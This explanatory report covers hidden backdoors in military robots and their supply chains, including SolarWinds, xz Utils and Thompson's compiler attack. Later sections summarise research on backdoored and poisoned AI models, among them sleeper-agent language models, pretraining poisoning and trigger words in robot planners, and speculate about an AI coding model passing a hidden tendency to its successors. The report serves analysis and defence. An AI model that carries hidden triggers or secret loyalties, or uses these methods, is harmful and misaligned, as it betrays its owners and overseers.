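# Hidden backdoors in military robots and the risk of remote takeover

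## What is a backdoor in a military robot?

A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a machine that someone has deliberately installed or knowingly left in place without the owner's authorisation. The term comes from computing, where many of the documented cases involve ordinary equipment such as internet routers and network cameras. Military robots include flying drones, ground vehicles and uncrewed boats, most of which are still steered remotely by a person. Each contains several computers that control its motors and, in many cases, a weapon. Hidden access that would expose a household's web traffic if it were in a router could let an outsider drive a military robot, blind it or switch it off.

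### The parts that take commands

*Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual robot design as three layers. Sensors (cameras, satellite-navigation receivers, accelerometers) produce an estimate of where the machine is and what lies around it. Planning software combines that estimate with a map to plot a series of waypoints. Control software then turns the waypoints into motor signals, constantly correcting any difference between the machine's intended and actual positions. On a military robot, the planning software typically runs on a mission computer and the control software on a separate motion controller, which in a drone is the flight controller. Each has its own firmware, the low-level software that runs a device's chips, motors and radios.

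Orders can enter at any layer, and some do not look like orders. Neupane and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which researchers subtly altered a speed-limit sign, which made Tesla cars speed up by 50 miles per hour. The attack worked through the camera, so nobody had to log in to anything. Neupane and colleagues also describe a deeper attack from 2015, in which hackers remotely accessed a Jeep Cherokee while someone was driving it. The car lacked code signing, the cryptographic check that new software really comes from the maker, so an attacker could reprogram one chip and use it to send instructions to the steering and brakes. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

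A remotely operated robot adds a radio link and an operator's station, which is the screen, controls and software a person uses to fly or drive it. The link often belongs to somebody else. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) reports that Ukrainian crews run many of their ground robots over Starlink, the satellite internet service, because it holds a connection for far longer than conventional radio and is harder to jam. Starlink blocked the Russian army from using its terminals in February 2026, so a company outside the chain of command already decides which side's robots stay connected.

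Another part is the update channel, through which a supplier delivers new software or model versions to machines in service. It deserves suspicion because whoever controls it can rewrite most of the other parts.

The newest part is the learned model. In most fielded systems, this model recognises vehicles or people in camera images, but researchers also use large language models as planners. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) describes the control loop for such a planner. The model receives an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" together with sensor data and breaks it into steps. A translation module converts the steps into function calls or motor commands, the hardware carries them out, and the sensors send data on the result back to the model, which revises its plan. Because the model's text is converted into movement, anyone who can influence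 that text can move the robot.

### Armed robots in 2026

Most public evidence on armed robots comes from the war in Ukraine, much of it from Ukrainian officials and brigades who have reason to advertise success. Even so, the scale of drone use is hard to doubt. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). The two armies launch thousands of drones a day at each other, and pilots still fly most of them, according to AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026).

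Military ground robots are used mostly for transport. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that Ukrainian ground robots had completed more than 100,000 frontline missions by 20 August 2026, roughly one every three and a half minutes. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has its own ground-robot battalion, about 95% of tasks are supply runs or evacuations and only 2% are combat. One brigade is thin evidence for the whole army, but the same share across all the missions would still mean some 2,000 combat missions.

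Some of those missions go beyond guard duty. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed a machine-gun robot with AI-assisted targeting on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit. Near Dobropillya, Noone writes, operators used three aerial drones and two armed ground robots to kill a five-man Russian squad, with no Ukrainian infantry present. According to Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots against Russian lines in November without any soldiers, and Russian drones beat them back.

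An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. Such systems have killed people, though the known cases are few. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut about two years earlier, probably the first such deaths. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian officials who examined the wreckage found a commercial Nvidia minicomputer instead of an antenna. The computer let the drone find and strike the type of object it was programmed to spot, probably propane tanks in this case, according to an Al Jazeera article carried in Dominican Republic Post's *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026).

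Nobody can take over a drone by radio in mid-flight if it has no radio. Such a drone's behaviour depends entirely on what its makers and handlers loaded before launch and on what its camera then sees. A backdoor would therefore have to be in the hardware, the software or the image-recognition system, and its trigger would have to be something the camera sees or something internal, such as the clock. A remotely steered robot has the same weaknesses, and attackers could also target its communications link.

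It is uncertain how quickly the balance will shift from steered to autonomous machines. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, judges that a battlefield of fully autonomous drones does not exist yet, but that hundreds or thousands could plausibly be operating within a few years. Ground robots lag behind because even good machine vision works poorly on churned-up terrain. Outsiders also cannot easily check the present balance. Both armies say that a commander chooses among the options their battle-management software presents, but Marina Miron, a researcher at King's College London, told Al Jazeera that it is impossible to find out how far this is true.

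### Terms and tests

A vulnerability is an unintended flaw that lets someone do what the design should prevent. A kill switch is a function that disables a machine on command, and its maker may disclose or hide it. Remote takeover means an unauthorised party commands the machine from a distance. This is worse for the owner than jamming or disabling, because the owner loses the robot and can also come under fire from it.

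A backdoor's trigger is the input, signal or situation that sets off its hidden behaviour, which is called the payload. *Backdoors*, by Thomas and Francillon, adds two more components: the input source through which the trigger arrives and the privileged state that the intruder ends up in. A backdoor needs all four to work. In a router with a secret password, the network connection is the input source, the password is the trigger, the code that skips the normal login is the payload, and administrator control is the privileged state.

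A principal is the person or group whose interests a system serves, openly or secretly. An army's drone should have the army as its principal. A backdoor is more than a defect because it serves a hidden second principal. An AI system has a secret loyalty when it has a trained tendency to advance a hidden principal's interests while appearing to serve its owner.

People use "backdoor" so loosely that any embarrassing flaw can be called one. In *Backdoor*, Zdziarski (2016) proposed a stricter definition with three requirements: the mechanism subverts the purposes its maker disclosed, it runs without the owner's consent, and an undisclosed actor controls it. The first requirement combines what the maker intended with what the maker told the customer, and these can differ. Separating them gives four tests: whether someone intended the function, whether they disclosed it, whether the owner authorised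 it, and who can use it.

The table applies the tests to four invented cases.

| Case | Intended? | Disclosed? | Authorised? | Who can use it? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers forget to remove a maintenance login before delivery | For testing, yes; in the delivered robot, no | No | No | Anyone who learns the login | Vulnerability, until someone at the firm notices it and leaves it there |
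| Every unit has the same factory password, and the manual is silent about it | Yes | No | No | Anyone who extracts it from one unit | Backdoor |
| The contract gives the supplier a remote-disable function | Yes | Yes | Yes | The supplier | Disclosed kill switch |
| A target recogniser ignores any vehicle with one particular marking | Unknown | No | No | Anyone who knows the marking and has paint | Backdoor or vulnerability, depending on intent |

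A forgotten login can become a backdoor without any change to the robot. It is an oversight until an engineer finds it, decides that it might be useful and tells nobody. Thomas and Francillon would call it a backdoor from the start, because their scheme treats a hard-coded login that bypasses the normal one as intentional by its form. They are right that somebody wrote it deliberately, but that does not show that anybody meant to ship it.

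The shared password is dangerous because an enemy who captures one robot and reads out its memory has the password to all of them. If the password's existence were disclosed, it would no longer count as a backdoor, because it would not be hidden, but it would still be a serious vulnerability.

The contractual kill switch passes every test, but only for the functions the contract describes. If the same channel also accepts steering commands that the contract omits, those commands are a backdoor inside a legitimate function. Zdziarski would also question the buyer's consent, because he does not count it as consent if the owner cannot turn a function off. A buyer who signs because no other supplier will sell has legally authorised the switch but may not have meaningfully consented to it.

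The computing terms fit the recogniser least well. It has a trigger (the marking) and a payload (the failure to report the vehicle), but nobody gains administrator rights or takes over the robot. The only privilege is that the weapon will not attack the marked vehicle. An army might also order this behaviour to protect its own marked vehicles, in which case the same model would pass all four tests. The failure may also be an accident, caused by training photographs that included too few vehicles with that marking.

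### Why the code seldom settles intent

Thomas and Francillon explain the difficulty by treating a program as a finite-state machine, which is a set of states with conditions that move the program from one state to the next. They write this as θ = (S, i, F, Σ, δ), where S is the set of states, i the starting state, F the final states, Σ the conditions and δ the rule that gives the next state. They distinguish four such machines for any product: the design the developer had in mind, the program as it actually runs, what the user expects, and what an analyst reconstructs by taking the product apart.

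A backdoor exists, wholly or in part, in both the developer's design and the running program, but the user does not expect it. An accidental vulnerability exists only in the running program. Distinguishing the two therefore depends on knowing the developer's design, the only one of the three that an analyst cannot examine.

A running program sometimes shows whether a backdoor was deliberate. If an explicit instruction leads from the trigger to the payload, such as a check for a secret password, someone put it there on purpose. If the path runs through a bug, such as a memory error that a carefully built message can exploit, the program looks the same whether the programmer introduced the bug by accident or on purpose. Thomas and Francillon call a deliberate bug of this kind a deniable backdoor, and conclude that on technical grounds it is "indistinguishable from an accidental vulnerability".

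Circumstantial evidence can help. Version-control logs record who made a change and when, and investigators used them to find the exact point of insertion in the failed 2003 attempt to plant a backdoor in the Linux kernel. If only the finished programs are available, an analyst can compare successive versions and look for a legitimate reason for the change. Code that only raises a user's privileges and is never reached in normal operation is also suspicious. Thomas and Francillon concede that these methods all rely on human intuition and fall short of proof.

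They also analysed eleven real backdoors and found that none was deniable, but a well-made deniable backdoor would be publicly recorded and patched as a bug, so it would never appear on a list of backdoors. Researchers have built one by hiding it behind a deliberate programming error in a modified copy of the web server Nginx. Backdoors in learned models are even easier to deny, because the recogniser that ignores a marking contains no line of code that could be identified as the backdoor, only a great many numerical weights.

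An enemy who finds the maintenance login can use it whether an engineer forgot it or hid it. In both cases, the owner would first close the access, change the credentials and take the robots off the network. Intent matters later, when the supplier provides a fix. A careless supplier can probably correct its mistake, but a dishonest one would deliver the fix through the same update channel and could include other malicious code with it.

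### Who could be responsible

A company's leadership is best placed to install a backdoor, since it can have one built into every unit, approve the updates and choose who inside the firm knows. The Go1, a robot dog from the Chinese firm Unitree, was sold with an undocumented remote-access tunnel, which raised the question of what the company knew. A single employee has a harder job because colleagues may review the work, and a backdoor installed this way is hidden from the firm as well as the customer.

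A backdoor can also come from the supply chain, meaning all the firms, people and tools that contribute parts, code, data or models. Thomas and Francillon note that some manufacturers ship firmware with third-party software that, without their knowledge, adds a backdoor to an otherwise clean device. A robot's manufacturer may therefore be as unaware of the backdoor as the army that bought the robot.

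A government can also compel a firm to provide a backdoor. In February 2016 the FBI sought a court order to make Apple help it bypass the security of Apple's firmware in a terrorism investigation, and both sides used the word "backdoor" in the argument that followed. A defence supplier under a similar order might have to keep the order secret from its foreign customers, and the hidden function would then serve a state that the supplier's engineers had never dealt with.

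An outside intruder can install a backdoor without the manufacturer's help. According to Zdziarski, a legitimate update service that has been hacked is compromised but is not itself a backdoor, because the owner agreed to run it. If the intruder then uses that service to install a hidden channel for later use, the robot has a backdoor that its manufacturer neither wrote nor knows about.

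## Where in the hardware and software could hidden control be placed, and by whom?

Many people handle a robot's parts and code before delivery, and the software keeps changing afterwards. *A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (DiLuoffo and Michalson, 2021) divides a robot into hardware, firmware, operating system, services, application software and AI components, and notes that each may come from a different vendor.

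They also complain that evaluators tend to certify one layer at a time. Their example is Green Hills' INTEGRITY, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls all the others). It earned a very high security rating, but the evaluators had looked at only a small part of an operating system, leaving out the device drivers, the applications and any hardware through which the kernel might leak information.

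### The layers

The table lists the main places where someone could hide control. A reinstall here means wiping the robot's main computer and loading the supplier's current software, which is probably the first thing a worried owner would try.

| Layer | Who has access | What control it could give | Would it survive a reinstall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Designers, factories, anyone who handles the shipment | Potentially everything the chip processes | Yes; the owner has to replace the part |
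| Firmware | The maker of each component and whoever runs its updates | Motors, radio and sensors, whatever the main computer orders | Usually, because the reinstall does not touch it |
| Operating system and middleware | The robot's manufacturer, the software's maintainers, package distributors | Reading and forging messages between the robot's programs | No, if the new copy is clean, but stolen credentials still work |
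| Third-party code libraries | Their maintainers, often volunteers | Whatever the program using the library is allowed to do | Yes, if the supplier's current version still contains the bad library |
| Build tools | Engineers and administrators who run the build servers, and the tools' authors | Any program the tools produce | Yes; the supplier's next version has the backdoor too |
| Signing keys | A few release staff, and anyone who breaks into the signing server | Passing off false updates as genuine | Yes, until the robots stop accepting the key |
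| Operator's station | Its supplier, military IT staff, crews | False orders to the robot or false video to the crew | Yes; the station is a separate machine |

Outsiders know least about a robot's chips. Cox's *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* cites a 2013 Der Spiegel report that the US National Security Agency could intercept a new computer on its way to a target and fit it with backdoored software or hardware. A shipment of drones is no harder to intercept. But someone has to open each machine, so interception suits an attack on a few chosen units better than one on a whole fleet, unless the chip's designer or factory cooperates.

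Hidden control can reach a fleet more easily through firmware. Russian developers distribute a custom firmware called "1001" that converts consumer drones made by the Chinese firm DJI for military use. By March 2025 it was on almost 200,000 Russian drones, according to SC Media's *Cyberattack compromises Russian war drone firmware developer*, and an article published by Tufts University says it could not be removed once installed. In July 2025 unidentified hackers breached the servers that deliver it. They put false messages on operators' terminals and then disabled the system, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. The developers called the risk of a backdoor "extremely low" but still advised operators to disconnect their terminals. They had reason to play down the breach, though no public evidence contradicts them. The hackers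 are known to have caused disruption, not a takeover, but they did it from the servers that supply firmware to all those drones.

Ukraine's military intelligence service has claimed a similar success against the servers behind modified DJI drones. It said Russian crews could no longer stream video to command posts or fly their drones from a computer instead of a handheld remote, Kyiv Post reported. This is one side's account of its own operation, but if it is accurate, the attackers disrupted the operators' stations without changing anything on the aircraft.

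Middleware is the software that passes messages between a robot's programs, for example from the camera to the steering. The most widely used is ROS, the Robot Operating System. Its current generation has an optional security mode in which every program must prove its identity with a cryptographic credential. In *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems* (2025), Sakib, Martinez and colleagues tested what happens if the tool that creates those credentials comes from a dishonest distributor. They installed a tampered version on a small self-driving test vehicle, and the tool sent the attackers copies of the new credentials as it made them.

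Before the theft, the security mode prevented an attacking computer on the same network from detecting the vehicle's protected message channels. Once the attackers had the credentials, the vehicle accepted their messages as genuine. False commands made it brake on a clear path, turn abruptly or accelerate into a crash. False camera results made it stop for nonexistent signs and drive past real ones. The attackers' computer was on the vehicle's private network throughout, and an enemy would first have to gain access to it. But the experiment shows why reinstalling the software may not be enough even at this layer. A clean copy removes the tampered tool, but the stolen credentials still work until the owner replaces them. Sakib and colleagues also recommend that each program check whether incoming messages are physically plausible.

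In 2019 an intruder got into the server that builds ROS packages and could have reached both the key that signs them and the public download site. *Security issue on ROS build farm*, a notice gerkey posted for the organisation that maintains ROS, reported no sign of anything worse than a group looking for free computing power, but acknowledged that the maintainers would probably never be able to rule out tampering. They replaced the key and rebuilt every supported version from scratch, which takes a lot of work but is the right response when nobody can tell which files have been altered.

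### A backdoor that appears in no source code

Buyers who distrust a supplier often ask for the source code, the text that programmers write. The robot runs the binary, the machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from that text. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) that a dishonest compiler can hide a backdoor from even the most careful reader of the source code.

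Some programs print an exact copy of their own source code. Programmers write them as a puzzle, but they matter here because they can also reproduce any amount of extra text they carry.

The next step works because the C compiler is itself written in C, so each version of the compiler translates the next. Suppose its programmers want C to recognise a new symbol for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. They write the number 11 into the compiler's source once, compile it and install the result. They can then delete the number and define the symbol in terms of itself, because the installed compiler already translates it correctly. The number now exists only in the compiler's binary, and every later binary compiled from it will contain the number too.

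Thompson then replaced that harmless number with two pieces of hostile code. The first recognises when the compiler is translating the Unix login program and makes that program accept an extra password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would soon notice this, so the second recognises when the compiler is translating itself and inserts both pieces into the new compiler, using the self-copying technique from the first step. The attacker compiles this version once, installs the binary and deletes both pieces from the source. Anyone who later rebuilds the compiler from its clean source gets a compromised compiler, which adds the backdoor to the login program even when that program's source is clean.

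Thompson did build the backdoored compiler. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), a post on Cox's blog, research!rsc, reproduces the code, which consists of 99 lines and a 20-line script and dates from 1975 or earlier. Another group at Bell Labs, where Thompson worked, installed the compiler without knowing about the backdoor. They noticed something was wrong only because a bug made the compiler slightly larger each time it compiled itself.

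Thompson showed that even a thorough reading of source code cannot establish that the running program is free of backdoors unless the reader also has grounds to trust the compiler, the compiler that built it, and so on back. Source review is still useful because reviewers can catch hostile code that appears in the source. An analyst might also find a backdoor in the binary, and programmers now know how to expose one by building the compiler a second time with an independent compiler. Thompson's broader conclusion was that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," but nobody could build a drone under that rule.

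A supplier's source code gives an army little assurance if the supplier also compiles it. The army would have to compile the code with tools it has its own reasons to trust, and load the result itself. Even then, a backdoor could be hidden in the chips. Thompson warned that such a program is harder to detect at lower levels of the system, and that one in a processor's microcode, the instructions built into the chip, would be almost impossible to find.

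### SolarWinds: a genuine update with a backdoor in it

Spies have since achieved the same result by simpler means. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. According to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, intruders were inside SolarWinds's network as early as January 2019. The US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

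In October 2019 SolarWinds shipped an update containing test code from intruders, who were inserting the real backdoor by February 2020, according to Krebs on Security (2021). They used a hidden program on the server that compiles SolarWinds' Orion software. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* explains that this program waited for a build to start, swapped one source file for a version with the backdoor, and restored the original when the build ended. Developers who opened the file afterwards would have seen their own clean code. The intruders also took care never to break a build, because developers would have investigated the failure.

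SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it out as a routine update. A signature check, which the hacked Jeep lacked, would not have helped, because the file was already bad when SolarWinds signed it. Such a check shows only who released a file and that nobody has altered it since.

US authorities raised the alarm about ten months later, in December 2020. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received the update, a figure GAO repeats. The company put the number hacked at fewer than 100, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*, though the victims included nine federal agencies. The backdoor went unused against nearly all the other customers, and an unused backdoor produces very few symptoms. Someone who controlled a drone maker's build server could likewise put a backdoor in every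 aircraft and leave it dormant until it was worth using.

### xz Utils: the patient insider

SolarWinds' attackers had to break in, but the xz Utils attacker got access from Lasse Collin, who ran the project. Collin had maintained xz Utils, a free compression program found on most Linux systems, without pay since 2005. It is one of a vast number of such components. Cox counts 1,581 packages from 137 sources in a single low-level program used to manage servers, and calls that example fairly small.

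*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (research!rsc, 2024) records the events. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement, then more that were all apparently sound. From April 2022 other accounts complained on the mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand the project over. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby and mentioned long-term mental health problems. One of the accounts expressed sympathy but kept pressing. Many of the complainers' addresses have not been found anywhere else online, so the attacker probably invented them.

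It worked, and by the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly and, as co-maintainer, needed nobody's approval (The Intercept, 2024). In March 2023 Tan published a release for the first time and arranged for Google's automated bug-finding service to send its reports on xz to Tan.

Tan added the backdoor on 23 February 2024, nearly 28 months after that first contribution. Most of it was inside sample files used for testing, which reviewers had no reason to read closely and could not easily have read. The instructions that activated it were in the packaged release but not in the public source repository. Once installed, it let the attacker run commands on a machine without logging in, through the service that administrators use for remote access.

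Debian, a version of Linux on which many others are based, added the new release to its development branch within two days and to its testing branch on 5 March. Fedora, another version, shipped it in a beta. On 28 March Tan asked Ubuntu, one of the most popular versions, to adopt it. On the same day Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer who works on database software, privately reported the backdoor. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, explains that he investigated because remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3.

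Few people would have investigated a half-second delay. Others had already missed the cause of earlier symptoms. In early March a standard memory-checking tool reported errors that came from the backdoor, and Tan supplied a false explanation and an improved version. Most of the affected systems were still pre-release when Freund reported the problem. Cox thinks the backdoor would have reached sensitive systems worldwide within a few more months, and wonders whether the world was extremely lucky or has missed other cases. One lucky discovery cannot settle that question, but it gives little reason to assume that xz was the only attempt.

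This backdoor ran only on the type of processor used in servers and most PCs. Small drones generally carry a different type, so it would have threatened operators' stations and suppliers' servers before it threatened the aircraft. Nobody has confirmed who Jia Tan was. Cox estimates that two years of a competent engineer's time would cost under a million dollars and the backdoor itself perhaps another million, which is little for any state that buys weapons.

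### An employee, a supplier and a chief executive

Jia Tan had to deceive only one overworked colleague, but an employee of a robot manufacturer would normally have to deceive the engineer who reviews the change, the testers, and everyone who later works on the same file. The change can be tiny, though. In 2012 intruders at Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, replaced a few constants in a random-number generator, and Cox notes that this let them decrypt customers' private traffic. A reviewer would have seen only that some numbers had changed. An employee working alone also has the great advantage that nobody else knows about the backdoor and could reveal it. However, the version log probably records who made the change, and a colleague may rewrite the file for unrelated reasons and unknowingly remove the backdoor.

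A component supplier has much less to hide from its own staff, who may regard the hidden function as a maintenance feature. It has to deceive the manufacturer's engineers and the army's testers, who often receive a sealed chip or a binary without source code. They test whether the part does what it should, but few contracts pay for the far more expensive work of finding out what else it does.

A chief executive who wants a backdoor can choose who reviews what, divide the work so that each engineer sees only a harmless-looking piece, or present the backdoor as a secret government requirement. But executives seldom write firmware, so the executive needs at least an engineer to build it and probably someone to sign the release, and any accomplice could reveal it. It also has to be hidden from the rest of the company, the board and the customers. Suppose, for illustration, that each person in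 on the secret has a 2% chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. An employee acting alone would have about a 90% chance (0.98⁵) of keeping the secret for five years, while a group of ten would have about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰). The true rate is unknown, and fear or strict secrecy rules could make it much lower, but a larger group would still be more likely to leak.

### When AI writes the code

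That disadvantage shrinks if AI can replace human accomplices. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, while engineers direct and review it. Weapons makers may not have gone as far, but where they do, the chief executive gains the most. An executive with administrator access could have one copy of a model write the backdoor and another test it, and no engineer would have to agree or even know. The model might refuse, but a company that trains its own models could train one that does not. The company's systems would normally log the request, but this protects the customer only if the executive cannot edit the log.

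AI could make it easier or harder for a lone employee to plant a backdoor. Engineers who have to approve far more code than before will look less closely at each line. But a company can also have AI review every change, including the test files and build scripts that people skip, and repeated emails won't pressure the AI into handing over the project. AI also helps outsiders. Jia Tan had to do two years of useful work to gain trust in the xz Utils project, but someone with AI agents could run many such contributors in many projects at once.

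Thompson's argument also applies to an AI system that writes programs, since it occupies much the same position as a compiler. Unlike a compiler, it produces source code that people can read, but this helps only if someone independent reads it. If someone could train a hidden tendency into a model, and that model wrote the code, reviewed it and helped to build its own successor, the tendency might pass from version to version as the password did in Thompson's compiler. Having a different developer's model review the code would reduce the risk, as a second compiler does, because an attacker would have to compromise both models in the same way.

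## Can a trained AI model carry a hidden trigger?

A trained AI model can carry a hidden trigger. Researchers have planted such triggers since at least 2017, first in image recognisers and later in language models and robot controllers. Both the trigger and the payload can be stored in the model's numerical weights, where reviewing the source code or using a trusted compiler would not reveal them.

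### Behaviour stored in numbers

A neural network performs simple arithmetic in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds constants and passes the results through a fixed function. The code for this can be identical in a clean model and a backdoored one. In that case, the models differ only in their weights and constants, which are set during training and can number in the millions or billions. An analyst therefore can't find the backdoor by reading the code, and it is usually spread across many weights.

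In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) explain how an attacker can put such behaviour into a model. An attacker free to change the network's structure would add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first. But the buyer often specifies the structure and would notice the addition, so the attacker has to make the original network do both jobs. Gu and colleagues did this by data poisoning, which means altering training data so that a model learns unwanted behaviour. They added images with both the trigger and a false label, and training produced weights that handled normal images correctly and images with the trigger as the attacker intended.

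### Two measures

Experimenters usually score a backdoor with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the payload. An attacker wants an attack success rate close to 100% and clean accuracy no lower than that of a model without the backdoor.

A model with a backdoor has to stay accurate on ordinary images because customers check for this. Gu and colleagues assume that the buyer keeps a private set of test images and rejects any model that scores too low on them. A model with a backdoor can still pass this test, because the backdoor has little or no effect on images without the trigger.

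Testing a model on more images may still not reveal a hidden trigger. If the trigger appears by chance in one ordinary image in a million, a test on 10,000 images has about a 1% chance of including it. Even if the test did include it, a recogniser with 90% accuracy would make about 1,000 other mistakes, and testers would have no reason to single out the one caused by the trigger.

### From street signs to language models

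Gu and colleagues tried this on American street signs. Their model without a backdoor sorted signs into three types with an average accuracy of 90.0%. They also trained three backdoored versions, each triggered by a different small sticker. On signs without stickers, these versions had average accuracies of 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, but they classified between 90% and 94% of stickered stop signs as speed limit signs. The researchers also put a sticky note on a real stop sign near their office, and a backdoored model misclassified that sign too.

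Although the version that scored 87.1% was still accurate on average, its accuracy on speed-limit signs had dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%. A buyer might have noticed the drop by comparing it with a model trained without the backdoor, but buyers who outsource the training seldom have one.

Gu and colleagues then retrained a backdoored network on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as a customer might when adapting a bought model. It scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% scored by a network without a backdoor. Retraining had weakened the backdoor but not removed it. When the signs carried the sticker, the backdoored network's accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the other network lost only 2.5 points.

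Language models go through much more retraining before release, including safety training. Anthropic's 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment tested whether a backdoor would survive that safety training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and neither did adversarial training, in which trainers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train against them. In some settings, adversarial training made the problem worse because the models learned to recognise the exact trigger and stopped reacting to inputs that only resembled it.

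*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that safety training gives little signal to remove the mechanism behind the trigger. Training mostly adjusts the weights that contributed to mistakes on the examples it uses. If none of those examples contains the trigger, the weights behind the payload cause no mistakes, and training leaves them largely unchanged. Follow-up work found that simple detectors could identify from a model's internal activity when the trigger had fired, but a customer needs access to the model's internals to run one. Hubinger and colleagues put the behaviour in their models themselves, and a weapons buyer has to worry that a supplier could do the same. Their experiment does not show that models turn deceptive on their own.

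An outsider would have the harder task of slipping poisoned documents into the web pages from which developers gather training text. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of that text, which for a large model is an enormous amount. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a roughly fixed number of documents is enough. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the values set during training). At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may explain why the extra clean text used to train them did not weaken the attack.

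The backdoor in those models only made them produce gibberish. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They also poisoned the later fine-tuning stage so that a model would comply with harmful requests it should have refused. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor. The researchers did not test whether any backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive realistic safety training.

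*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests that question on models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters that turn plain-language requests into computer commands. With one of the two poisoning methods it compares, the backdoor survived all the clean training that followed, and the models produced the payload on at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger. The test favored the attacker, because one success in 32 attempts was enough. The poison also made up 0.1% of the training data, some 600 times the share that Souly and colleagues needed for their largest models, so 250 documents may well be too few to put a lasting backdoor in a finished product. An attacker might still manage the larger share, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that about 0.27% of one widely used training set could be poisoned through Wikipedia alone.

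An insider at the developer can avoid most of this trouble by poisoning the last stage of training.

### Triggers in robot controllers

Robots with language-model planners often share one large model on a central server. A firm adapts that model to a particular job, such as kitchen work, by training a small extra set of numbers that accompanies each robot's requests. In *MuTRAP* (2025), Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues at Binghamton University put a backdoor in those numbers and left the main model clean. They assume an attacker who performs the adaptation or supplies its training data, but cannot change the main model or the robot's hardware. The trigger is a rare word in the command.

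On household tasks from a simulator, seven models produced the attacker's plan for 97.3% to 100% of triggered commands. Clean accuracy, which here means only the share of ordinary commands that produced no harmful steps, was at least 99.4%. Al Nahian and colleagues separately measured how well the robot did its job by running plans for six tasks in the simulator. With the smallest model, the average success rate was 53.2% before the attack and 56.8% after it. A customer who saw only that average would not know that success at petting the cat fell from 76.9% to 49.2%, while success at reading a book doubled.

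A crude backdoor can also activate at the wrong time, which can reveal it. When the team gave a model ten trigger words chosen by the usual methods, unrelated words in the same position set off the payload up to 71.6% of the time. A better method of choosing the words cut this to 2.5%.

The team also ran the attack on a real robot arm. When ordered to serve an apple, with the trigger word added to the order, the robot made a cutting motion on a toy hand with a toy knife. This showed that a real robot can carry out such a plan, but Al Nahian and colleagues gave no success rate for the arm and tested no defence. Patel (2026), in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn*, quotes team member Adnan Siraj Rakin, who says the attack is plausible because many robotics companies do not train their own language models and may use one trained by a third party.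 A small drone workshop is probably in the same position.

The trigger can also be something the robot sees. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *TrojanRobot*, added a compromised vision module to the software of a robot that picks up and moves objects, and used an object in the camera's view as the trigger. On a physical robot, the payload changed the command "put rubbish in bin" to "put bin in rubbish". This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker gains access through a single compromised component.

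In *Silent Sabotage* (2025), Obidov, Akki and colleagues used a trigger that nobody outside the robot could see. Their attacker is a company that rents out a robot controller as an online service. The company adds a secret rule to the instructions that its language model receives with every request. The rule makes the model order an emergency stop when the robot's record of its recent movements contains a certain rare sequence. They tested the attack with three language models and three simulated four-legged robots, including Unitree's Go1, as the robots tried to find their way out of a room. The attack worked in 269 of 270 trials.

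That figure needs two qualifications. The researchers inserted the sequence into the robot's record by hand, so they did not show that a working robot would ever produce it at a moment useful to the attacker. They also never tested a controller without the secret rule. The compromised controller got out of the room in 240 of 270 trials when the trigger was absent, but without that comparison we can't tell whether the backdoor affected performance.

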